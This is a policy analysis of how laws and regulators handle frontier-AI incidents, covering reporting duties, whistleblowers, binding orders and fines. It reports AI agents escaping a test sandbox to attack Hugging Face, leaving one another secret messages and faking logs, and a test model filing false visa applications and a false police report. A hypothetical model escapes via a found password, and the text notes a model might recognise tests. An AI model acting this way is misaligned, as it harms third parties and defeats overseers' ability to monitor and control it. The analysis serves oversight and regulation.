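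Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. But Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

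Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had been killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena, who examined that clause in July, thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, though the public facts didn't show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest element to establish.

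KQED gives a different reason, which is that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking.

METR's investigation, published two weeks after Snow spoke, strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive. It found that they had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. The remaining question is whether the attack showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents evaded control and attacked a real company without human direction, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists both behaviors. But the break-in did limited damage, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but the question seems closer than he implied, and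 the company normally decides it first.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. It probably had a better chance, since it listed a model acting without a user's request as a possible incident. But it also required the incident to increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made a similar argument. The EU's Code is clearer, because companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not they expect it to lead to catastrophe. It is still disputed whether EU law covers a model that escapes during testing.

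A shorter deadline alone would have changed little. OpenAI says that on 20 July it connected the attack to its agents, and it told the public the next day, sooner than any of these laws would have required a report. Officials did not get prompt warning of the earlier signs or detailed answers afterwards. Arnold and Llerena list some of the details officials would need, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the models had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. They recommend that laws cover unexpected behaviour and security failures even if no one has been hurt yet, and let agencies adjust the definition of an incident and investigate. An agency could accept a brief notice while the company contains the problem and demand a fuller account later.

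For now, outsiders depend heavily on what the company allows. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to investigate OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. A coalition of 15 states demanded information after the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California subpoenaed OpenAI, but its complaint alleges that the company returned only "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

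In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would address a weakness, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. But the quoted wording covers only monitoring, so legislators would still need to require companies to report what they find.

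### The White House statement of October 2026

On 9 October the White House Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had created five days earlier, said that notifying the government of incidents and repairing the harm was a national security obligation and "not optional".

The statement followed Anthropic's disclosure that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through the State Department's public website in August and one in May, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department processed none of them. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* adds that a model also sent Philadelphia police a false report of a killing. The Force demanded that companies report incidents immediately, help those affected and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement.

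Press accounts of the statement identify no statute or regulation as its legal basis. UA.News reports no mechanism for checking compliance, and RMF24 notes that the Force specified no penalties. A White House task force can't create a legal duty without a statute, a rule made under a statute, or a contract with the company. A company that ignored the statement might anger the administration, but on the public evidence it would not break any law unless another rule already required the report.

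The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work, and its recommendations are due by mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The members also commissioned a report on AI risk, but did not discuss new laws or rules. On 17 October the Force's head, Jay Clayton, called the reporting process a central priority, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the Force was considering mandatory reporting. This suggests that the reporting duty announced a week earlier was still a demand and not yet a requirement.

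### Employees who report what the company does not

An engineer may know about an escape long before any official does. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" for reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53.

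Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. The person who reported gets monthly updates on the investigation, and officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except those that accuse them. If a developer retaliates, the employee can ask a court for a quick order to stop it and may recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. This demanding standard is probably the strongest part of the protection.

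However, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who finds a suspicious log while working on something else may not qualify, and legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' objections that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards they had sought.

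SB 53 protects a safety engineer who reports to the attorney general, so "illusion" goes too far in that case, but the critics are right about nearly everyone else. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a violation of law. It offers much less to those who report a danger that no law forbids, and such dangers are common in a field with few rules. SB 53 also doesn't name Cal OES or journalists among the protected recipients, so an employee who warned Cal OES about a lawful but dangerous practice would have a weaker claim than one who warned the attorney general.

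If an OpenAI safety engineer had noticed the irregular activity in May, they might have struggled to show a specific danger of catastrophe, and would have done better to argue that the company was breaking its own framework. California could make reporting easier by protecting all staff and contractors who report a serious safety risk to an official in good faith. EU law already comes closer to this. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff, though it too mainly covers breaches of law.

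### Exchange between governments

Under SB 53, California's attorney general and Cal OES may forward incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The act doesn't mention foreign governments, and "state agencies" probably means California's own, so it is unclear whether officials could send a report to regulators in the EU or New York.

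The list omits the summaries of internal risk. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because information about unreleased models is what national security officials would most need, and a state agency can do little with it alone. Legislators could fix this by adding the summaries to the list and requiring every recipient to keep them confidential.

Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, if they have a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this route, since the AI Office may soon know more about American models than American officials do. The British and American institutes have also exchanged information through joint testing. In 2024 they evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together and published their results.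 That cooperation depends on political goodwill and can weaken quickly, as it did when the White House asked companies in September 2026 to keep new models from AISI.

### Why companies hold information back

Concern about trade secrets is the easiest objection to answer, because a regulator doesn't have to publish what it reads. SB 53's redaction clause covers only the documents that companies publish, so companies can't use it to redact incident reports to Cal OES. Legislators could also require companies to file unredacted system cards in confidence.

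Hazardous details need more care, because an account of how agents escaped a sandbox may help someone else repeat the attack, especially if other companies run the same flawed software. Security researchers usually tell the affected companies first and publish after those companies have repaired the flaw. A regulator could follow that practice and warn vulnerable companies without naming the developer that reported the problem.

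Competitors, journalists or hackers could use public-records laws to request these reports, so California exempted incident reports, internal-risk summaries and employees' reports from disclosure under its law. Cal OES must instead send the legislature and governor an anonymised summary of incidents every year from January 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. There are so few developers that officials may have to remove most of the useful detail to keep a company anonymous. An exemption that expired once the company had fixed the problem would protect the response and still let the public learn from the incident.

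Companies that want to warn each other directly have to consider antitrust law, which restricts cooperation among competitors. American antitrust officials said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns, because technical warnings reveal little about prices or business plans. Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust law in 2015, but let the statute lapse for six weeks in late 2025. The exemption would fit a report of a software flaw better than a report that a model had deceived its developers. Congress could extend it to specified safety information and exclude prices and release dates. Companies could also send warnings through a government body, so that rivals wouldn't have to communicate directly.

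Companies' fear of punishment is harder to remove, and the FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic have probably strengthened it. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so a company might reasonably wonder whether a warning sent to Michael's new system will end up in an FTC investigation.

### The aviation model

American aviation has dealt with this fear for half a century. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. That airline warned its own pilots, but the crew that crashed never received the warning.

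When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their mistakes, few wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn. FAA regulations forbid the agency to use the reports in enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes.

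A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of it from another source. The violation must be inadvertent and not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also not have been found in violation in an FAA enforcement case in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

An AI version could give engineers the same protection for reporting near misses, such as an agent that probes the limits of its sandbox but doesn't get out. It wouldn't cover the Hugging Face attack, because that attack harmed someone else, just as the aviation protection doesn't cover accidents. The company would have to report such an attack to a regulator that could investigate and punish the company. The protection should also cover only the report itself, so that a company couldn't shield its logs from prosecutors by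 attaching them.

NASA's incident-reporting system would not transfer perfectly to AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands, but people in the AI industry could probably guess which of five laboratories had reported an unusual escape. NASA's system also protects individuals, while AI companies worry about their own liability. The FAA has a separate programme for airlines, and generally does not fine an airline that promptly discloses and corrects an inadvertent violation. An AI regulator could make the same offer, but refuse it to companies that had ignored earlier warnings or failed to make a promised repair.

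## From safety recommendation to binding order

A regulator that learns of a danger may still be unable to make the company remove it. Suppose the experts testing the Texan company's model give it 300 ordinary office tasks on a closed network. In six runs, the model finds a password in an old file and uses it to leave the network. The experts recommend that the company require a person's approval for every command the model runs until the company has retrained it. They also recommend delaying a more capable successor, due in eight weeks, until they have repeated the test on it. The company answers that the stray password was a flaw in the test and that it will release the successor on schedule.

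Under a voluntary agreement, the company could leave it at that. A law can give the recommendation more force in five steps.

| Step | What the company must do about the escapes | Where the step exists |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to reply | Say by a deadline whether it accepts the recommendation, and give reasons if it doesn't | US transport safety |
| Negotiated commitment | Carry out a fix agreed with a regulator that could otherwise open a case | UK data protection |
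| Binding commitment | Carry out the fix it offered, because a formal decision now requires it | EU rules for online platforms and AI models |
| Order to fix | Add the approval step whether or not it agrees | EU AI Act |
| Restriction or withdrawal | Limit or stop the supply of the model | EU AI Act |

### Why persuasion needs a threat behind it

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explained in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) why a regulator should have severe powers and seldom use them. They drew the regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base and the loss of a licence at the tip. The regulator starts with persuasion because it takes few resources, and because companies that meant to comply resent punishment and may start to hide things. It moves up a step if a company refuses and back down when the company cooperates.

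In this account, persuasion works because both sides know what follows a refusal. Suppose the approval step would cost the Texan company $5 million in lost sales. The company may well refuse if the only consequence is criticism. But if it also faces a one-in-ten chance of losing European sales worth $200 million, refusing costs $20 million on average, and it will probably accept the recommendation without an order. The middle steps matter because the company knows that a regulator whose only sanction is withdrawal is unlikely to use it over six escapes in a test.

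The company must also believe that the regulator will act. An early draft of the 2026 amendments to the AI Act required the AI Office to open proceedings over certain AI products whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. The next draft only allowed the office to do so, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. The final law also leaves the choice to the office. This discretion lets the office bargain with companies, but they may come to expect that it will never do more than bargain.

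*Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), by Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, makes the more basic criticism that climbing step by step may be the wrong approach to a potentially catastrophic risk, and that a regulator may have to start near the top. An inspector can spend months persuading a factory to mend a leaking pipe, but an AI model may do its damage the first time it escapes into a hospital's network. The paper also points out that companies break rules for different reasons. Threats won't help a developer that wants to prevent escapes but doesn't know how. Both points apply to frontier AI and favour a law that lets the regulator start at whichever step suits the finding.

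### A duty to reply

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can subpoena evidence, but it can't compel anyone to adopt its recommendations. When it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, federal law requires a written reply within 90 days saying whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none. The reply is public and must include a timetable for whatever the department accepts and reasons for whatever it refuses. Airlines and manufacturers also receive recommendations, but this law sets no deadline for them to reply.

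The NTSB has long reported that recipients accept just over 80% of its recommendations. That is a high rate for a body that cannot enforce them, but it doesn't measure how quickly recipients act, and the board may avoid making recommendations it expects everyone to reject.

For decades, the board has failed to persuade the FAA to stop letting parents hold children under two on their laps on American flights. In 1990, after a crash at Sioux City, Iowa, the board recommended requiring a separate seat and restraint for every such child. The FAA declined. In 2005 it explained that some families would drive rather than buy another ticket, and that the additional road deaths would outnumber the lives saved in the air. Thomas Newman and two other researchers had modelled the rule in 2003. They estimated that it would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in the air, but would increase total deaths if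 more than roughly 5% to 10% of the families drove. The board continued to disagree, but outsiders could test the FAA's reasons because the agency had published them.

A duty to reply would be easy to adopt for AI, because legislators wouldn't have to define what makes a model safe. The Texan company would have to publicly defend its claim that the password was a flaw in the test. The testers could then remove the password and rerun the tasks, or show that stray passwords are common in real office networks.

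A 90-day deadline would be too long for AI, because the successor model would have been on sale for a month before the reply was due. A deadline of ten working days, with no release until the company has replied, would make more sense.

The NTSB often addresses its recommendations to the FAA, which can ground aircraft, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. No American agency has comparable power over frontier models, so a recommendation about them would go to the company itself, and no regulator could step in if the company refused. The NTSB also usually reports after a crash, when the public is paying attention. Six escapes from a test network would put much less pressure on a company.

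### Negotiated commitments with a law behind them

Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), made more progress with AI developers. In October 2026, after a two-year programme examining how they used personal data to train their models, it announced that ten companies had made changes or committed to making them: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

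Many of the weaknesses were in the companies' reasoning and public statements. According to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), the companies had not said which interest justified each use of personal data at each stage of training. They offered little evidence that they needed the data, and used vague phrases such as "training data may incidentally include personal data". The companies agreed to rewrite their assessments, supply evidence about how well their training methods protect people, and publish clearer notices about training.

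These commitments have force because the law already required most of what the companies promised. Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a lawful basis for using personal data. The ICO concentrated on the "legitimate interests" basis, which a developer can rely on only if it needs the data for a genuine purpose and people's interests don't outweigh that purpose. The developer must also tell people what it does with their data, give them a copy on request and consider their objections. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* observes that existing law covers all the practices that concerned the ICO. If a developer abandons its commitment, the ICO can open a case over the underlying legal duty, order changes through an enforcement notice, and impose a fine.

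The ten companies that agreed could see that the alternative might be a formal investigation. The programme originally covered eleven developers, but the ICO paused its talks with X.AI after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok system, which people had reportedly used to make sexualised images of others. When it announced the investigation, ICO (2026) said it would consider representations from the companies under investigation before deciding whether they had broken the law and what to do about it. This looks like the pyramid at work, although nobody has shown that the investigation is why the other ten agreed.

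Negotiation can also halt an activity. The ICO says in *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) that its work with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta led to changes in their generative AI products, and that its interventions stop data processing until organisations can meet their legal obligations.

The October commitments are still hard to assess from outside. In its announcement, the ICO groups changes that companies have made with changes they have only promised, and doesn't say which company did what. The ICO also acknowledged that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with the law, and said it was raising the matter with the government. A developer could infer that the ICO is unlikely to punish a failure it considers partly unavoidable. But according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative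 AI Foundation Model*, the ICO also says that complexity is no excuse and that it will act where avoidable harms arise.

The ICO could negotiate over the Texan company's model only if personal data were at stake, for instance if the model had read customers' records after leaving its network. It is already asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI what risk assessments and safeguards they had in place when agents broke out of tests. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". But the ICO cannot use data-protection law to delay a model because it might help someone attack a power grid.

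### Commitments made binding

The EU's AI Act provides the three higher steps. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* page, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with a company before the Commission requests any measures. If a company whose model carries systemic risk offers to reduce a risk at EU level, the Commission can make the offer binding by formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation by offering to change their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law.

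The Commission has used the same procedure against an online platform. In April 2024 TikTok launched the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain, with a programme that gave users points for watching and liking videos and for inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as shopping vouchers. Under the Digital Services Act, TikTok should have assessed the risks, including addiction among children, before the launch. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and said that it intended to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. TikTok also committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal, and the Commission made these commitments binding on 5 August.

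The case took 105 days, much less time than most disputes between the Commission and large technology companies. The threat of suspension stopped the programme within two days, much as Ayres and Braithwaite would predict. But TikTok only had to give up a new feature in two countries, and anyone with the app could check that the rewards had gone. A frontier developer may have to limit its main product, and outsiders can't easily see whether it has retrained a model.

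The Texan company's commitments would therefore need to include a test. The company could offer to require human approval for every command, retrain the model, and let the same experts repeat the 300 tasks before it removed the approval step. If the model still escaped in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing no escapes in 300 tasks would be less than 1 in 400. A result with no escapes would be good evidence that the retraining had worked, unless the model had learned to recognise the test. The commitments should also name the model's successor, because otherwise the company could honour them for the old model while selling an untested new one.

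The European Commission could reopen the case under the implementing regulation it adopted in July 2026 if the company broke the commitments. It could also do so if it had closed the case because of misleading information, or if the systemic risk had changed significantly.

It is less certain that the Commission could fine the company just for breaking its commitment. For AI products such as chatbots that a company builds on its own model, the 2026 amendments, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, expressly allow a fine for breaking a binding commitment. The article on fines for models mentions measures that the Commission has requested, but not commitments. The Commission might have to prove a breach of the Act itself, or request the promised fix as a measure and fine the company if it doesn't comply. Legislators could remove the doubt by using the same wording for models as for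 products.

### Orders to fix or withdraw a model

If the dialogue fails, Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with the duties that apply to all providers of general-purpose models, such as documentation and copyright, and with the duty of companies outside the EU to appoint a representative there;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level;
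- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

"Request" sounds optional, but the Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply.

The Commission can take the second kind of measure only after it or its own experts have evaluated the model. A warning from AISI or from a firm the developer hired might prompt an evaluation but couldn't replace one. The Commission would meet this condition in the Texan case, but by early December 2026 it had not met it for OpenAI or Anthropic.

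The wording on restriction and withdrawal does not require an earlier evaluation. The Commission only has to consider the measure "necessary and appropriate", so on paper the most severe measure has fewer conditions than an order to fix the model. In practice, the EU's general principle of proportionality requires the Commission to choose a less burdensome measure if one would remove the danger.

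A proportionate response to six escapes in 300 runs would probably start with the approval step. If the model then tricked its human supervisors into approving an escape, the Commission could bar the company from supplying the model for customers' internal networks but leave it available as an ordinary chatbot. If the company couldn't prevent escapes in any use, the Commission could order it to withdraw the model from the EU.

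Withdrawal is practical when customers reach the model over the internet, because the company can switch off their access. A company that has published its model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so the Commission has to act before a dangerous model's weights are released. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of technology companies, warned that measures against a model could affect many applications built on it and could be technically unworkable for open-source models.

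### Interim measures

An Article 92 evaluation takes weeks, and the Texan company's next model is due in eight weeks. The regulation of July 2026 lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, the Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient before the company has had a full chance to rebut it.

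The six escapes show a danger, but the Commission must also point to a breach of the Act. If the company planned to release a more capable successor without repeating a test that its predecessor had failed, the Commission could argue that the company had breached its duty under the Act to assess and reduce systemic risk. The decision might bar the release until the experts had completed the test. The regulation sets no maximum length for such a ban, so the Commission should set one itself.

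When the Commission consulted on its draft, CCIA Europe argued that this power exceeds the AI Act. It said that the Act and the EU's general law on market surveillance allow interim measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation can't create a power missing from the law it implements. It also objected that the draft gave providers no right to be heard first. It wanted the provision removed, or at least limited to cases with evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission kept the provision without that wording.

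The objection is serious. The Commission threatened to suspend TikTok's rewards under the Digital Services Act, which contains an article on interim measures. The AI Act has no such article for models. The articles that authorise the July regulation cover arrangements for evaluations and safeguards for companies facing fines, and a ban on selling a model is hard to describe as either.

The Commission's best reply is that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, so the regulation only describes an early use of that power. The Act also gives model providers the procedural rights in the market-surveillance law, which normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before a measure takes effect. In an emergency, the authority may act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. If a court struck down the interim power, the Commission might still reach the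 same result through Article 93, so the Commission would be wise to cite both provisions in any order it issues.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, by contrast supported the power in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), but called it arbitrary to confine it to the period before the Commission opens proceedings. The final regulation keeps this limit, so if the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic this winter, as it reportedly plans to, and then learns of another escape, it may have to fall back on Article 93. The institute also asked for confirmation that interim measures can reach models already on sale. The regulation doesn't expressly confirm this, but its reference to preventing a model from being "made available" seems broad enough to include continuing sales.

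### Mistaken orders and the cost of waiting

The experts could be wrong about the Texan company's model. Six escapes in 300 runs are unlikely to be due to chance, since the true rate is probably between about 1% and 4%. The experts are more likely to have misread what happened. The instructions may have implied that the model could use any password it found, or the test network may have lacked protections that every bank has.

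The larger the accident a delay might prevent, the less sure the Commission needs to be before it holds back the successor for six weeks. Suppose the delay costs the company and its customers $60 million, or $10 million a week. Suppose also that, if the finding is right, the successor has a 5% chance of causing a $4 billion accident in those weeks, an expected loss of $200 million. The delay is then worthwhile if the finding is more than 30% likely to be right. If the worst plausible accident would cost $400 million, the expected loss is only $20 million, and even a certain finding wouldn't justify the delay.

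Nobody can estimate these numbers well for a new model, but the comparison supports Baldwin and Black's point that the worse the possible harm, the less certainty a regulator should demand before it acts. The chance of an accident matters as much as its size, so the Commission shouldn't ban a model just because someone can imagine a catastrophe. An order can also move a danger elsewhere, as the FAA feared would happen if families drove instead of flying. Customers who lose access to one model may switch to a rival's that nobody has tested as closely, and defenders may lose a tool that finds flaws in their software.

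The Commission can reduce the cost of a mistake by first ordering a one-week hold while a second team repeats the test with clearer instructions. If the escapes disappear, the hold will have cost the company $10 million. If they continue, the company can no longer use its main defence, and a longer order would be easier to justify in court.

### What appeal the company has

Appeals matter at the top two steps. A company needs no appeal against a recommendation or a duty to reply, because it can refuse to make the change, and it would have little to challenge in commitments it offered itself.

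The Texan company would have two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the order. To get the order suspended in the meantime, it would have to show a plausible case and the prospect of serious, irreparable harm before the judgment, and the court would weigh its interests against the public's. EU judges rarely regard lost revenue as irreparable, so a large developer would probably have to keep its model off the market while it waited. Judges tend to defer to the Commission on complex technical questions and ask mainly whether it got its facts right and reasoned coherently. A company with evidence that the test network was misconfigured would therefore have a better chance of winning than one that interpreted the results differently.

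A company facing a fine gets some protections that a company facing a ban doesn't. It receives the Commission's preliminary findings, can see the evidence, and has at least 21 days to respond in up to 50 pages. The draft had allowed 14 days, and CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks. The court can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but it can only uphold or annul an order to restrict a model. A frontier developer needs stronger protections against a ban, because it might lose more from six weeks off the market than from many fines. The Commission could correct this by giving the company the test records with any order and reviewing the order as soon as the company replies.

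British data-protection law favours the company more. A company that appeals against an ICO enforcement notice usually doesn't have to comply until the tribunal decides, unless the ICO has declared the matter urgent. The tribunal can also reconsider the facts. These rules protect companies from mistaken orders, but also give them a reason to delay. The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 over children's privacy, and TikTok agreed to pay only in September 2026, when it withdrew its appeals.

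A challenge in the EU's courts can easily take as long. By the time the judges annulled a mistaken order, the Texan company would probably have replaced the model. The company could sue the Commission for its losses but would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law, and an honest mistake about a difficult test would seldom qualify.

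## Penalties, other leverage and the capacity to use them

A company that receives an order can obey it, appeal, or ignore it and accept the fine. It has much the same choice with a framework or a reporting duty, and the choice depends partly on money. The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In a simple version for companies, breaking a rule does not pay when

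G < pF + L

- G is the gain, meaning the extra profit from breaking the rule compared with obeying it.
- p is the chance, between 0 and 1, that a regulator catches the company and fines it.
- F is the fine the company would actually pay, which may be well below the legal maximum.
- L is whatever else the company expects to lose, such as customers, contracts and damages in private lawsuits.

In an illustrative case, a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion skips tests it had promised, releases a model early and gains $100 million, less than two days' turnover. L is zero, so only the fine can deter the breach.

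A $1 million fine can't deter this company, because even if the regulator catches every breach, the company keeps $99 million of the $100 million it gains from each one. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million. A breach would then lose money on average if the chance of being caught and fined exceeded 100/600, or about 17%, so the regulator would have to catch and fine roughly one such breach in six.

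This assumes that the regulator imposes the full 3%. If it imposes a quarter of that, $150 million, p has to exceed 67%, and a fine below $100 million would never be enough. Delay also weakens a fine. If the company expects to pay the $600 million seven years after the breach, and discounts future money by 10% a year, the fine is equivalent to paying about $308 million today, and p has to exceed 32%.

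Small fines can still get companies to comply with duties that cost little. If a transparency report takes $200,000 of staff time, a $1 million fine makes skipping the report more expensive on average than writing it once the probability of being fined (p) exceeds 20%. Fines of this size are therefore better at making companies publish documents than at making them postpone a lucrative release.

### What the condition leaves out

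The condition assumes that a company acts like one person carefully weighing risks and rewards. In practice, managers make the decisions, and a manager who earns a bonus for an early launch may have left before the shareholders pay the fine. Many companies also obey the law without weighing the penalty against the gain, because their staff would object to breaking it or because they think the rule is right. Others break rules by accident, and a larger fine prevents these violations only if it makes the company spend more on precautions.

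The terms also affect one another. A heavier fine gives a company more reason to hide a breach, which lowers p, and it may lead judges to demand stronger proof. The condition also omits harm to other people. A company might gain $100 million from a release that exposes hospitals to an attack that would cost far more. If the damage could exceed everything the company owns, no fine can make it bear the full cost, so a regulator may do more good by stopping the release than by punishing the company afterwards.

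### The maximum in each regime

| Law | Maximum fine | Most the example company could pay |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million for one violation |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as New York | Same as New York |
| Breach of an FTC order | $53,088 per violation; each day of a continuing failure can count separately | About $19.4 million for one failure lasting a year |
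| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million |

The maximum penalty rises for repeat offenders in New York (New York State Senate, *Violations*) and in the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, but not in California (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). In all three states, the amount depends on the severity of the breach.

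Legislators in California and New York had considered larger fines, but those would not have deterred the company in the example either. California legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million while the bill was pending, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and Morrison Foerster report that New York's maximums fell from $10 million and $30 million. When the Illinois law was signed, Attorney General Kwame Raoul conceded that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" but called it a beginning, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

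An attorney general could raise the total penalty by alleging several violations, such as a skipped test, a missed committee review and a misleading report. But California would need 100 violations, each fined the maximum, to match a $100 million gain.

The FTC's figure comes from eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. It normally rises with inflation each year, but the White House budget office (OMB) cancelled the 2026 increase because a government shutdown left it without October 2025 price data. The FTC can seek this penalty only from a company already under an order, and it would have to prove 1,884 violations to reach $100 million. That many violations are possible when one broken duty affects many users, as Facebook's $5 billion settlement suggests.

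California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state relies on in its suit against OpenAI, allows only $2,500 per violation, but judges can count each deceptive communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related advertising law for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The state may therefore recover far more for misleading statements about safety than SB 53 allows for breaking a safety framework.

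The official text in the European Commission's *Article 101* limits fines to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to carry out a measure, or failing to give access for an evaluation. Christoph contradicts this by giving a limit of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access to a model. His figure probably comes from Article 99, which uses it for misleading information given to national authorities and certification bodies.

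If the lower limit applied, the example company could refuse access and risk a fine of up to $200 million to avoid an evaluation that might expose a breach carrying a fine of up to $600 million. With the same limit for both, the company gains less by refusing. Article 101 also mentions "periodic" penalty payments but gives no rate, so it is unclear whether the Commission could charge a company for each day it kept the testers out.

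The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

### Closing a market

Losing a market can cost a company more than a fine. The EU can order a developer to withdraw a model, though it had not used this power by early December 2026. Illinois will also restrict market access, but not on safety grounds. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and a company that doesn't file pays only $1,000 a day plus the fees it owes.

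Governments have used other laws to close their markets to AI products. In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company denied that EU law applied to it. A year later, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's Grok because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people. Both countries restored access within about a month, after xAI promised or added safeguards.

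A regulator can ban a product only if a statute authorises it, and the ban must usually be proportionate. A ban deprives the country's own users of the product, and a company may prefer to leave a small market rather than comply.

### Government contracts

A government that buys AI can require outside testing in its contracts, usually without a new statute. The requirement binds only companies that want the work, and if a company breaches it, the government can normally end the contract and claim damages. These contracts can be large, such as those worth up to $200 million each that the US Defense Department awarded to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025.

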